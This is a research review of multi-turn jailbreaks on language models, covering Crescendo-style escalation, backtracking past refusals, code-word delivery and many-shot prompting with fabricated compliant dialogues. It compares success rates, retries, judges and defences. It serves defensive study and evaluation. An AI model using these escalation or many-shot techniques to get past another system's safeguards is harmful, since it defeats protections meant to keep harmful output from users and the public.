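The best-known evidence that multi-turn attacks defeat defences built against single-turn ones comes from human attackers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI asked experienced red teamers to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench in four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three people could independently try each behaviour, with up to 30 minutes each. The researchers also ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of the defences, and took the automated results for the fourth, CYGNET, from its developers' paper.

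| Defence | Human multi-turn ASR | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, people achieved success rates above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. In this table, only LAT and CYGNET meet both conditions. People broke RR on about half the behaviours, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks in the researchers' own tests.

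The gap is still large, but conversation length is only one possible cause. The red teamers could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit, change the model's temperature (the randomness of its replies) and draw on their experience. They chose to use more than one turn in 91.6% of their successful attacks on HarmBench behaviours, but the study had no comparison group limited to one turn, so it is unclear how many of those attacks needed the extra turns. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated rates one-to-one, which would require equal budgets.

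The red teamers' comments help explain why backtracking is useful. RR began to produce gibberish after certain trigger words, so the attacker had to start again or return to an earlier point. It was also hard to get LAT to comply once it had refused, but DERTA could often be persuaded within the same conversation. Ending a conversation after a refusal also gives some protection. CYGNET's chat interface ended the conversation when its safeguard triggered, but its API let the user continue. Counting successes after the safeguard had triggered would have raised the human ASR from 70.4% to 77.5%.

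### Why earlier compliance might weaken refusal

One explanation comes from social psychology. In a 1966 experiment by Freedman and Fraser, people who had agreed to display a small road-safety sign were later more willing to accept a large one. Weng and colleagues built their attack on this foot-in-the-door effect. An earlier paper with almost the same title, *Foot In The Door* (2024), explains jailbreaks through cognitive consistency, people's tendency to act consistently with what they have already done or said. The evidence is indirect. Attacks designed around this explanation succeed, but they would also succeed if models simply continued the pattern of the preceding text.

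Russinovich and colleagues tested the second possibility by removing turns from a short Crescendo conversation meant to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked for general background, the second asked about the word itself, and the third requested the paragraph, referring to the word only as "it". The researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" rather than "I", the usual start of a refusal.

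| Messages sent | Probability of compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, then second | 99.99% |
| Second, then third | 17.3% |
| First, second, then third | 99.9% |
| First, second, then a third that names the word indirectly but explicitly | under 1% |

The context clearly mattered, and it seems to have worked by making an indirect request look like an ordinary continuation. A simple rule that compliance leads to more compliance fits the results less well, because the model still refused the third message most of the time when it had answered the second without the first. The last row is also hard to reconcile with a general weakening of refusal, because a more explicit wording failed almost every time even with the full history in place. When the model's last reply was restored one sentence at a time, compliance generally rose as more of it returned. Compliance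 still reached 100% when the most influential sentence was left out, so no single sentence was responsible. These results cover one mild task and a model from 2023, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

A third explanation is that developers often teach refusal with short, single-turn conversations, as Li and colleagues point out. A model may then learn to refuse a harmful request that arrives alone but fail to recognise the same request at the end of a long exchange. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a large difference between single-turn and multi-turn attacks on a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states associated with harmful output. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, whereas earlier researchers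 had measured an average of 3.8% for unfamiliar single-turn attacks. However, the Crescendo attacks had up to ten turns and ten backtracks, and the automated scorer's results did not always match the researchers' definition of success.

Models can learn to resist at least some kinds of escalation. Rahman and colleagues report attack success rates for Llama 3 8B before and after training on SafeMTData, a set of multi-turn safety conversations from the ActorBreaker team. ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 79.0% to 21.4%, and Crescendo's fell from 60.0% to 12.0%. But X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%, so the training did not carry over to an attacker that varied its plans more widely.

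### Success at each turn

To find out when escalation works, a tester needs the chance of success at turn $t$ among conversations that have not yet succeeded:

$$h_t = P(\text{success at turn } t \mid \text{no success before turn } t).$$

Statisticians call this the hazard. Cumulative success by turn $T$ follows from it:

$$F_T = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

Cumulative success cannot fall as $T$ grows, because a later failure does not undo an earlier success, but the hazard can. Suppose a tester starts 800 conversations, each with a different goal. Half the goals are unbreakable, and the other half break with probability 50% at every turn. The expected results are as follows.

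| Turn | Conversations still unbroken at the start | Successes | Hazard | Cumulative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 600 | 100 | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 500 | 50 | 10.0% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 450 | 25 | 5.6% | 46.9% |

The hazard fell in this example because the breakable goals left the pool, not because any goal became harder. The average success probability falls in the same way among scenarios that survive many separate attempts. A falling hazard does not show that later turns are less effective against any given goal. A rising hazard is more informative, because the loss of easy goals lowers the hazard. If escalation prepares the model as intended, the hazard should be low during the harmless opening, rise as the requests become more direct, and fall once mostly resistant goals remain.

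### Crescendo's successes and the turn limit

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, allowing at most eight turns and two backtracks per attack. Overall, 69.6% of the attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 48% on gpt-oss-120b to 81% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average. The turn count excludes backtracked exchanges, so an attack recorded as eight turns may have used ten queries.

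The failed attacks all lasted eight turns, because the program stopped a conversation only when the attack succeeded or reached the limit. Every conversation that ended earlier was therefore a success. Conversations ran long because the attack had not yet succeeded, so a lower success rate among long conversations does not show that they are safer. In the invented example, the attack succeeded in every conversation that ended within three turns but in only 5.6% of those that lasted four, even though a breakable goal was equally vulnerable at every turn.

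The same problem affected Ozmen and Majumdar's main project, predicting an attack's outcome from the path of the conversation. They converted each message into a list of numbers and measured how far and in what way those numbers moved from message to message. Their classifiers scored 0.991 on AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. Removing the number of turns from the data barely changed the score, because the total length of the path gave almost the same information. When they used only the first six turns of conversations with at least six, the score dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70.

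That comparison also gives an estimate of the hazard, the chance that an attack succeeds on a given turn if it hasn't already. Of the 7,525 conversations, 2,926 reached turn six. The other 4,599 must have succeeded earlier, so cumulative success after five turns was 61%. Of the conversations that reached turn six, 21.9% succeeded in turns six to eight. If the hazard was constant within each period, it was about 17% per turn for the first five turns and 8% for the last three.

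The later turns were less productive, but they still produced about 640 successful attacks and raised overall success by 8.5 percentage points. A test with a five-turn limit would have recorded all of these as failures. Some attacks that had failed by turn eight might also have succeeded with more turns. The average of 3.3 turns covers only attacks that succeeded within the limit, so it is a poor guide to how long a determined attacker might need.

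These results come from one attack and one automated judge. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also the most resistant target. The attacker was Llama 3.1 8B, a relatively small model, and a stronger one might have succeeded at different turns.

### An attacker that usually succeeds on turn one

*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to succeed in fewer turns. The attacker was a 3-billion-parameter model with a list of 40 persuasion techniques, such as storytelling and logical appeal. At each turn, it analysed the target's last reply, chose a technique and wrote a message. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score. A conversation's score for success was based on the highest value of $s_t/t$, where $s_t$ is the judge's harmfulness score at turn $t$. A reply on turn one therefore counted twice as much as an equally harmful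 reply on turn two.

With up to five turns, the attacker reached an average attack success rate of 87.3% on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For every model, the median turn on which attacks succeeded was the first, and the mean ranged from 1.20 to 1.37. The paper gives cumulative success at the first three turns, which can be used to calculate each turn's hazard, the chance that an attack succeeds on that turn if it hasn't succeeded earlier.

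| Target | Hazard, turn 1 | Hazard, turn 2 | Hazard, turn 3 | Cumulative success by turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 34% | 7% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71% | 67% | 23% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64% | 44% | 6% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 76% | 28% | 94% |

On Mistral, the hazard rose at turn two even though the easiest requests had already succeeded. A second message was therefore particularly useful against that model, whether because of the preceding exchange or because the attacker chose a better technique. By turn three the hazard had dropped sharply on all four targets, and the last two turns added less than one percentage point to each target's cumulative success rate.

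PsychJail succeeded on the first turn for 63% to 71% of the requests, so it is mostly a strong single-turn attack that benefits from a second try. The researchers had argued that rewarding early success would not reduce the method to a single-turn attack, because an aligned model would refuse a harmful request made without preparation. When they trained a version for Qwen without the preference for early success, its ASR was 2.6 points lower and its successes came later. The turn at which an attack succeeds therefore depends partly on what its designers reward, so PsychJail's early successes do not contradict Crescendo's later ones.

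PsychJail provides weak evidence against the foot-in-the-door explanation. Techniques based on commitment or relationships, including foot-in-the-door itself, accounted for 7.8% of the successful attacks on Mistral and at most 2.5% of those on each of the other models. The evidence is weak because the attacker chose which techniques to use, and its training discouraged any that needed several turns to work.

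### Which turns contribute

A successful ten-turn attack may include turns it didn't need. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), He, Wen and colleagues tested this by deleting one earlier exchange at a time from a successful attack, keeping the final request and generating a new final reply. The new reply was safe for 47.1% of the deleted turns, which they classed as critical. The other 52.9% were redundant, as the attack still succeeded without them.

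The split is only approximate. A new reply can differ from the old one by chance, even with the full history. Most of the successful Best-of-N prompts failed when sent again, and a similar effect here would make some unimportant turns look critical. A final request may also stop making sense when the text it refers to is missing. Conversely, two turns that have the same effect will both look redundant if the tester deletes only one at a time. Similarly, in the swear-word experiment, the model still complied after its most influential sentence was removed.

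In failed attacks, deleting a turn usually did not change the outcome, but for 5.9% of turns it made the attack succeed. This suggests that something in the deleted exchange had been keeping the model cautious. Backtracking exploits this effect by removing a refusal from the history.

Successful conversations tended to begin with safe messages and become more harmful later. In many failed ones, the attacker either revealed the harmful aim too early or was still asking harmless questions near the end. The best pace depended on the target. Attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B could recover from a refusal in the first two of five turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. An attacker who cannot delete a refusal therefore has more reason to restart against gpt-oss-20b than against Qwen, where the same conversation may still be worth continuing.

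## Whether longer conversations add more than extra attempts

A ten-turn attack gives the attacker ten queries as well as a conversation, so a higher ASR may reflect only the extra tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) presents an automated jailbreak that adjusts its prompts after each reply, and reports success rates of 86% with five turns and 35% with one. It attributes the difference to gradual steering and to a weakening of the model's defences over the conversation. But five independent single-turn attempts with an average success rate of 35% could give an ASR@5 of up to 88%. The comparison doesn't show how close to that limit they would come, so the rise to 86% could come mostly from retries, mostly from conversation, or from both.

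### A fair test

A tester could separate the two explanations by varying only the history that the target model receives. The same attacker would pursue the same goals twice, with the same number of queries each time. The target would see the whole conversation with each new message in one condition, while every message would start a new conversation in the other. In both conditions, the attacker would see all the replies and the judge's scores, so it could learn equally from its failures. The same judge would apply the same rule to every reply.

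The tester must still decide whether to send the same messages in the empty conversations as in the ones with history. If the messages are the same, any difference in success comes from the history, but a message that refers to an earlier reply as "it" makes no sense alone. Letting the attacker write new messages for the empty conversations avoids this problem, but then the wording also changes and could explain some of the difference.

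Even if history helps, it may not help enough to justify the queries. Suppose a harmful request succeeds with probability $p_0$ in an empty conversation and $p_H$ after $n-1$ preparatory turns. The attacker could have spent the same $n$ queries on separate attempts, so the conversation is the better choice only if

$$p_H > 1-(1-p_0)^n.$$

When $p_0$ is small, the right-hand side is about $np_0$, so a five-turn conversation that makes one harmful request must raise the chance of success about fivefold to match five single-turn attempts. The threshold is lower for an attacker who expects a ban after a few refusals, because five openly harmful requests are easier to notice than one.

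### The case that turns are mostly retries

According to He and colleagues, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that multi-turn attacks built on direct requests often gain little more than repeated single-turn sampling would, and that multi-turn tests can introduce extra judging errors. Because the argument concerns direct requests, it may not apply to gradual escalation, in which most turns contain no harmful request.

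Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested whether an attack needs multiple turns. They took 537 successful conversations from Li and colleagues' human red teamers and combined all the user's messages from each one into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. They formatted the messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short program. On GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, these prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time. Their success rate was up to 17.5 percentage points higher than that of the original conversations, and they used less than half as many tokens on average.

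The comparison gives the compressed version an advantage, however. Ha and colleagues scored each conversation once, but they tried the compressed version in three formats and their combined score keeps only the most harmful reply, so it effectively had three attempts. The red teamers had also written their messages for defended versions of Llama 3 8B, so some follow-ups may have answered replies that the new targets never gave.

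The experiment shows that an attack can often work without the target's own earlier replies. It provides much less evidence about the attacker's earlier messages, because the compressed prompt keeps them all. The red teamers also needed the conversations to find those messages, and the attack had already succeeded once in every conversation in the collection.

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) also deleted messages from the beginning of successful attacks by X-Teaming, which tries many planned conversations, and TROJail, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. They sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation where the target wrote new replies. On average, about half the messages were enough to reach the original score. A two-turn attack can only need 50% or 100% of its messages, so the reported averages of 73% for X-Teaming and 68%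 for TROJail imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of those cases, respectively.

These shares are probably somewhat too low. The researchers tried conversation endings of every length and recorded the shortest that worked, so one lucky reply could make a long history look unnecessary. They acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. They also stress that the deleted turns may have helped the attacker discover the later ones.

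Their next experiment was a fairer test. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker each had five turns per request to get six models to comply with 159 HarmBench requests, and up to five more turns on each request that had failed. The attacker could continue from the end of the failed conversation, or return to its highest-scoring turn with either the full history up to that point or only the shortest final part of that history that reproduced the turn's score. The table gives the results for the two most recent commercial targets.

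| Target and attack | ASR after five turns | Gain from the end of the conversation | Gain from the best turn, full history | Gain from the best turn, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming | 13.8% | 8.2 points | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ActorBreaker | 8.2% | 6.9 points | 6.9 points | 16.4 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, X-Teaming | 46.5% | 8.2 points | 8.2 points | 17.0 points |
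| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ActorBreaker | 26.4% | 20.1 points | 19.5 points | 23.9 points |

Shortening the history helped for every combination of attack and target. Finding the shorter history took extra queries, which explains some of the advantage for ActorBreaker, whose average rose from 6.1 to 8.6 queries per request. The extra queries explain less of the advantage for X-Teaming, because its attacks succeeded in fewer turns and the average stayed at about 16 queries with either history. Shortening also gave the attacker a chance to benefit from a lucky reply, because it continued from a replay only if the replay scored at least as high as the original. Still, the results count against the idea that a longer history steadily weakens a model, since some of that history seems to have hindered the attack.

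### The case that history matters in itself

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, kept an attack's content the same and changed only its delivery. They replaced the revealing words in a harmful request with code words. One version put the code and the request into a single prompt, while the other spread the code over several messages and made the request in the last. Both versions made the request only once, so the extra turns gave the attacker no extra attempts. On eight models of that period, the single prompt succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversation 24.1%.

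The averages were close, but the conversation and single-prompt versions often succeeded on different requests. Of the requests that broke Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. Of those that broke GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single prompt and none only as a conversation. Many of the failures on weaker models came from confusion about the code rather than refusal.

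Gibbs and colleagues ran each version once and acknowledge that chance may explain some of these differences. It could explain many of them, because if every request had a two-in-three chance of succeeding in each format, half of the requests that succeeded at all would do so in only one. Chance would not consistently favour conversations, but the Opus percentages could come from as few as 12 successful requests, of which five worked only as a conversation and one only as a single prompt. If each format were equally likely to be the one that worked, those six requests would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time.

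Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) ran a larger and cleaner comparison in *Automating Deception*. They used GPT-5 to fill in templates for 1,500 five-message scripts, each leading from innocuous messages to a harmful request. They then sent the final message to seven models, with and without the earlier exchange. The final message makes sense by itself, and the attacker follows the script regardless of the replies.

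The table shows their results for the 1,000 scripts about illegal activities. The last column shows an upper limit on ASR@5 for the final message alone, calculated by putting the rate without history into the simple formula for repeated attempts.

| Target | ASR without history | ASR with history | Upper limit for five separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 79.8% |
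| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 46.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 6.3% |

Conversation history raised the success rate by 12 to 33 percentage points on four of the GPT models. On GPT-4o Mini, the increase was far more than five separate attempts could have produced. The same is true of Claude 3 Haiku, but its success rate was so low that the difference hardly matters in practice. History also helped on GPT-4o and GPT-5, but five direct attempts without it might have worked as well or better. Kumarappan and Mujoo did not repeat the final message, so the actual success rate over five attempts (ASR@5) is unknown.

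The effect also depended on the request. For the 500 scripts designed to elicit offensive content, history lowered success from 73.8% to 66.0% on GPT-4o and from 78.8% to 68.2% on GPT-5 Mini, but raised it from 88.0% to 97.4% on GPT-4o Mini. The researchers had tuned the templates in preliminary tests to make the attacks effective, which may have favoured the version with history. A single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged the replies, but it agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time.

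*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection but offers weaker evidence on this point. Its 10,389 scripted conversations, each two to six turns long, succeeded more often than single-turn prompts with the same goals. The gap widened with the number of turns, reaching 44.8 points in one category at six turns. But a different program, ADV-LLM, wrote the single-turn prompts. The researchers also kept a newly generated conversation only if it had succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of test model and judge, which selects strong conversations whether or not extra turns help in general.

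The gap was narrower in a smaller test on 50 new requests, which apparently did not use this filter. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 8.0% for the original single-turn requests, 20.8% for conversations of two to six turns and 14.8% for conversations of seven to ten turns. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the three rates were 14.0%, 16.8% and 17.8%. The original requests were not optimised jailbreaks, so even the narrower gap may overstate the benefit of conversation.

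MultiBreak also shows that retries help attackers who already use multi-turn conversations. When Song and colleagues ran the same scripts up to ten times on Llama 3.1 8B, ASR rose from 68% to 94%, as judged by Llama Guard.

### Fewer retries with the same turn limit

The *MT-JailBench* experiments held the turn limit constant and reduced the number of extra attempts. The benchmark runs five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests with the same attacker model: Crescendo, Foot-In-The-Door, ActorBreaker, X-Teaming and Chain of Attack. Chain of Attack prepares a sequence of questions and measures how close each reply comes in meaning to the harmful goal.

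Conversations could last up to five turns. The generous budget allowed 50 queries and roughly the retries and restarts each attack's designers intended, including ten plans for X-Teaming and five actors for ActorBreaker. The limited budget allowed ten queries, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The benchmark also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only when three judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 were as follows.

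| Attack | 50 queries, own judge | 10 queries, own judge | 50 queries, three judges | 10 queries, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With its own judge, X-Teaming lost 25 points on GPT-5 and 16 to 31 points on GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. ActorBreaker lost 20 to 36 points across the four targets. Since the turn limit stayed the same, these losses come from fewer retries and fewer new conversations.

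With the generous budget, Crescendo's success rate hardly changed on GPT-5, and its largest change on any target was a gain of five points. That budget allowed more retries within a conversation but, unlike the budgets for X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, no restarts. The benchmark result therefore shows only that more than three retries per turn added little within one conversation. In the original Crescendo experiments, however, running ten separate conversations per request greatly raised the success rate on GPT-4. MT-JailBench also kept the conversation history in every condition, so it cannot show how much of Crescendo's remaining success depends on that history.

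### How the judge changes the answer

Changing the judge altered some results more than cutting the budget by 80%. When all three judges had to agree, Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 20.8%, and Foot-In-The-Door's fell from 71.1% to 12.0%. These were the two strongest attacks under their own judges, which give yes-or-no verdicts. With a limited budget and three judges, X-Teaming was the strongest attack on GPT-5 and Crescendo was second, while the order was reversed on the other three targets.

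A judge may also give a higher success rate to the attack it came with. On replies obtained by Foot-In-The-Door, that attack's own judge gave more than twice the success rate that the judge from Chain of Attack did, but the two judges gave similar rates for the other attacks.

A lenient judge can make a larger budget look more useful than it is, because false alarms accumulate over repeated queries. This may have happened with Chain of Attack. On GPT-4o, limiting the budget lowered its success rate by 12.0 points when scored by its own judge, but by only 4.4 when three judges had to agree. X-Teaming still lost 12 to 21 points across the four targets under the stricter rule, so lenient judging does not fully explain its dependence on retries and restarts.

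Requiring all three judges to agree can miss real successes and still let some false alarms through. If each judge recognises 90% of real successes and their mistakes are independent, all three will agree on only about 73%. The three judges in MT-JailBench were different prompts given to the same model, GPT-4o, so they may also have shared some false alarms. An attack also stops once its own judge reports a success, so a false alarm can end a conversation that might have succeeded later. Rechecking the last reply can't show whether it would have. The 20.8% for Chain of Attack may therefore understate what it could achieve with a stricter judge guiding it from the start.

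The best judge also varies with the target model. On the first attempt against the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of MultiBreak's conversations as successful, while a judge based on GPT-4o mini counted 26.6%. For CoSafe, an older set of conversations, the gap reversed on GPT-4.1 mini, where Llama Guard counted 1.9% and the GPT judge 55.2%. Llama Guard matched human verdicts 77% of the time on DeepSeek, compared with only 13% for the GPT judge, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the GPT judge did better, with 89% against 78%. Testers therefore need to use the same judge for single prompts and conversations, and also to check its error rates on both formats.

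### One strategy sampled repeatedly

Restarts could help because each one brings a new plan or because it gives the attacker another try. MT-JailBench compared up to 15 complete runs using Crescendo's message writer with the same number using X-Teaming's. The Crescendo writer followed the same general strategy in every run, with enough randomness to produce different conversations, while the X-Teaming writer received a new plan for each run. Both used X-Teaming's rules for revising messages and deciding whether to continue.

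Crescendo's version achieved most of its eventual successes within the first few runs. X-Teaming's improved more gradually, and the two ended at similar success rates. High coverage therefore did not require a large set of named strategies. The plans made the opening messages slightly more varied, but the difference mostly disappeared over the full conversations, perhaps because they all moved towards the same harmful goal.

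The two versions differed both in how they wrote messages and in whether they used new plans, so better messages could have made up for a lack of variety in the plans. In the benchmark's other tests, replacing Crescendo's message writer with those from other attacks substantially reduced success. Running one X-Teaming plan 15 times would have tested the value of new plans more directly.

### Where each explanation holds

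He et al.'s comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks shows how much the answer depends on the target. The table gives success rates for one attempt at each HarmBench request, all scored by the same judge. Multi-turn attempts could last up to five turns.

| Attack | Format | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single-turn | 34.6% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
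| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| ActorBreaker | Multi-turn | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-turn | 46.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |

On Qwen and Llama, the best single-turn attack beat all three multi-turn attacks. On gpt-oss-20b, no single-turn attack in the study exceeded 6% on any of three benchmarks, while ActorBreaker and X-Teaming succeeded on more than a third of the HarmBench requests. Crescendo had the same turn limit but reached only 10.7%, so conversation length alone does not explain the difference. The attacks also used different attacker models and numbers of queries, so the table cannot isolate the effect of conversation history.

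In MT-JailBench, retries and restarts account for a substantial part of the success of X-Teaming and ActorBreaker on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two Llama 3 models. A tester has little reason to assume that conversation is essential for models that a good single prompt already breaks, such as Qwen 2.5 7B. Conversation history clearly matters in itself for Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripts about illegal activities on GPT-4o Mini, where retries fall far short of the measured success rate. On GPT-4o and GPT-5, history made the request in the same scripts more likely to succeed, but it may not have been the best use of five queries.

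The gap between formats for gpt-oss-20b is large enough that conversation is a more plausible explanation than extra attempts, though a matched test could still show otherwise. The evidence for newer models is thinner. Wei and colleagues found that a short history worked better than a long one on GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they did not test an attacker that continued with no history.

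## Many-shot attacks and long contexts

In a many-shot attack, the attacker invents a long dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. The attacker writes both sides of this dialogue, whereas in an escalating conversation the target model writes its own replies. The attacker then sends the dialogue and the real request as a single query. This uses many tokens, but a limit on turns or attempts doesn't stop it.

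### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, after a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, the model translates the next English word (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*). A many-shot attack uses the same ability, but its examples show compliance with harmful requests.

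Earlier researchers had tried this with a handful of examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used hundreds, which the longer context windows of 2023 had made possible. (A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) They attacked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to producing violent or deceptive content. The success rate on the most harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On a milder test, which used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to change the behaviour of all five models.

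The examples did not have to cover the subject of the final request. For requests involving deception, examples from all the other harmful categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples about discrimination alone did not work. An attacker with varied examples can therefore seek a kind of answer that none of them covers.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues tracked the probability that the model assigned to a harmful reply written in advance. Unlike ASR, this measure registers progress even when the attack almost never succeeds. For a prompt with $n$ examples, they found

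$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply}\mid n\text{ examples})\right] = Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over different requests, and a lower value means a more effective attack. $C$ sets how high the curve starts, $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as the attacker adds examples, and $K$ is the floor it approaches as the number of examples grows without limit. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope $-\alpha$ and an intercept determined by $C$.

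This law differs from the one Hughes and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts, where $N$ counted separate tries and each try left the model unchanged. Also, $P$ is the probability of one exact reply, and a model can comply with a request in many different words, so the law does not give an ASR directly.

As the number of examples grew, performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, followed the same kind of law. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, removing one could damage the other. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger $\alpha$, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply.

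### Why the slope matters more than the starting point

Standard safety training raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$. Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, and tested them on attacks of up to 30. This training also raised $C$ but hardly changed $\alpha$. The trained models were harder to break with a short prompt, but each further example still helped the attacker about as much as before.

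The formula shows what this means for an attacker with more room. Suppose that $K$ is zero and that the attack starts to work when the left-hand side falls to some level $L$. The attacker then needs

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

examples. If training multiplies $C$ by $m$, it multiplies the required number of examples by $m^{1/\alpha}$. Take an invented case with $\alpha=0.25$, in which 128 examples used to be enough. Doubling $C$ raises the requirement sixteenfold, to 2,048. At about 270 tokens per example, roughly the average in the longest prompts for Claude 2.0, that comes to 550,000 tokens. A model with a 200,000-token window would be out of reach, but the same model with a million-token window would not. A developer could thus undo the protection by extending the window, without weakening the safety training at all.

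The same training is also less effective when the curve is steeper. With $\alpha=0.5$, doubling $C$ means the attacker needs only four times as many examples, and larger models had larger $\alpha$. Adding a second jailbreak to the prompt can lower $C$, which reduces the number of examples needed by the same exponent.

To stop the attack at every length, training would have to bring $\alpha$ close to zero or raise $K$ above $L$. None of the training Anil and colleagues tried did either. Anthropic's general-audience summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), notes that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

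### Replications and defences

Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the company hosting the model strips out the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. Unlike the earlier training, each measure on its own reduced the slope on most of the four test sets. Fine-tuning almost eliminated harmful replies to prompts with 48 examples, or 28 on one test set.

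The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Anil and colleagues tested on attacks up to three times as long as those in training, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained and tested over about the same range. A flat curve up to 48 examples does not show that it stays flat at 500. On one set of harmful questions, the fine-tuned model's curve was still falling, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that attacks would begin to succeed at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they put at four times the model's context window. However, other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models with 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could probably try an attack of that length.

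*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models. With 256 examples, the attack succeeded on 10.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of those to DeepSeek-V3, and both rates were higher than with 32 examples. Llama 3.1 8B was much more vulnerable, with a peak success rate of 63.5%, though the paper attributes this figure to 32 examples in one place and 64 in another. On commercial models, many-shot prompts were much less successful than two other attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming. Many-shot prompts with 32 examples succeeded on 10.2% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and 10.5% of those to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crescendo reached 46.0% and 57.0% on the same two models, and X-Teaming reached 89.3% and 36.4%. Crescendo and X-Teaming can adapt to the target's replies, so the comparison does not hold the attacker's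 resources equal.

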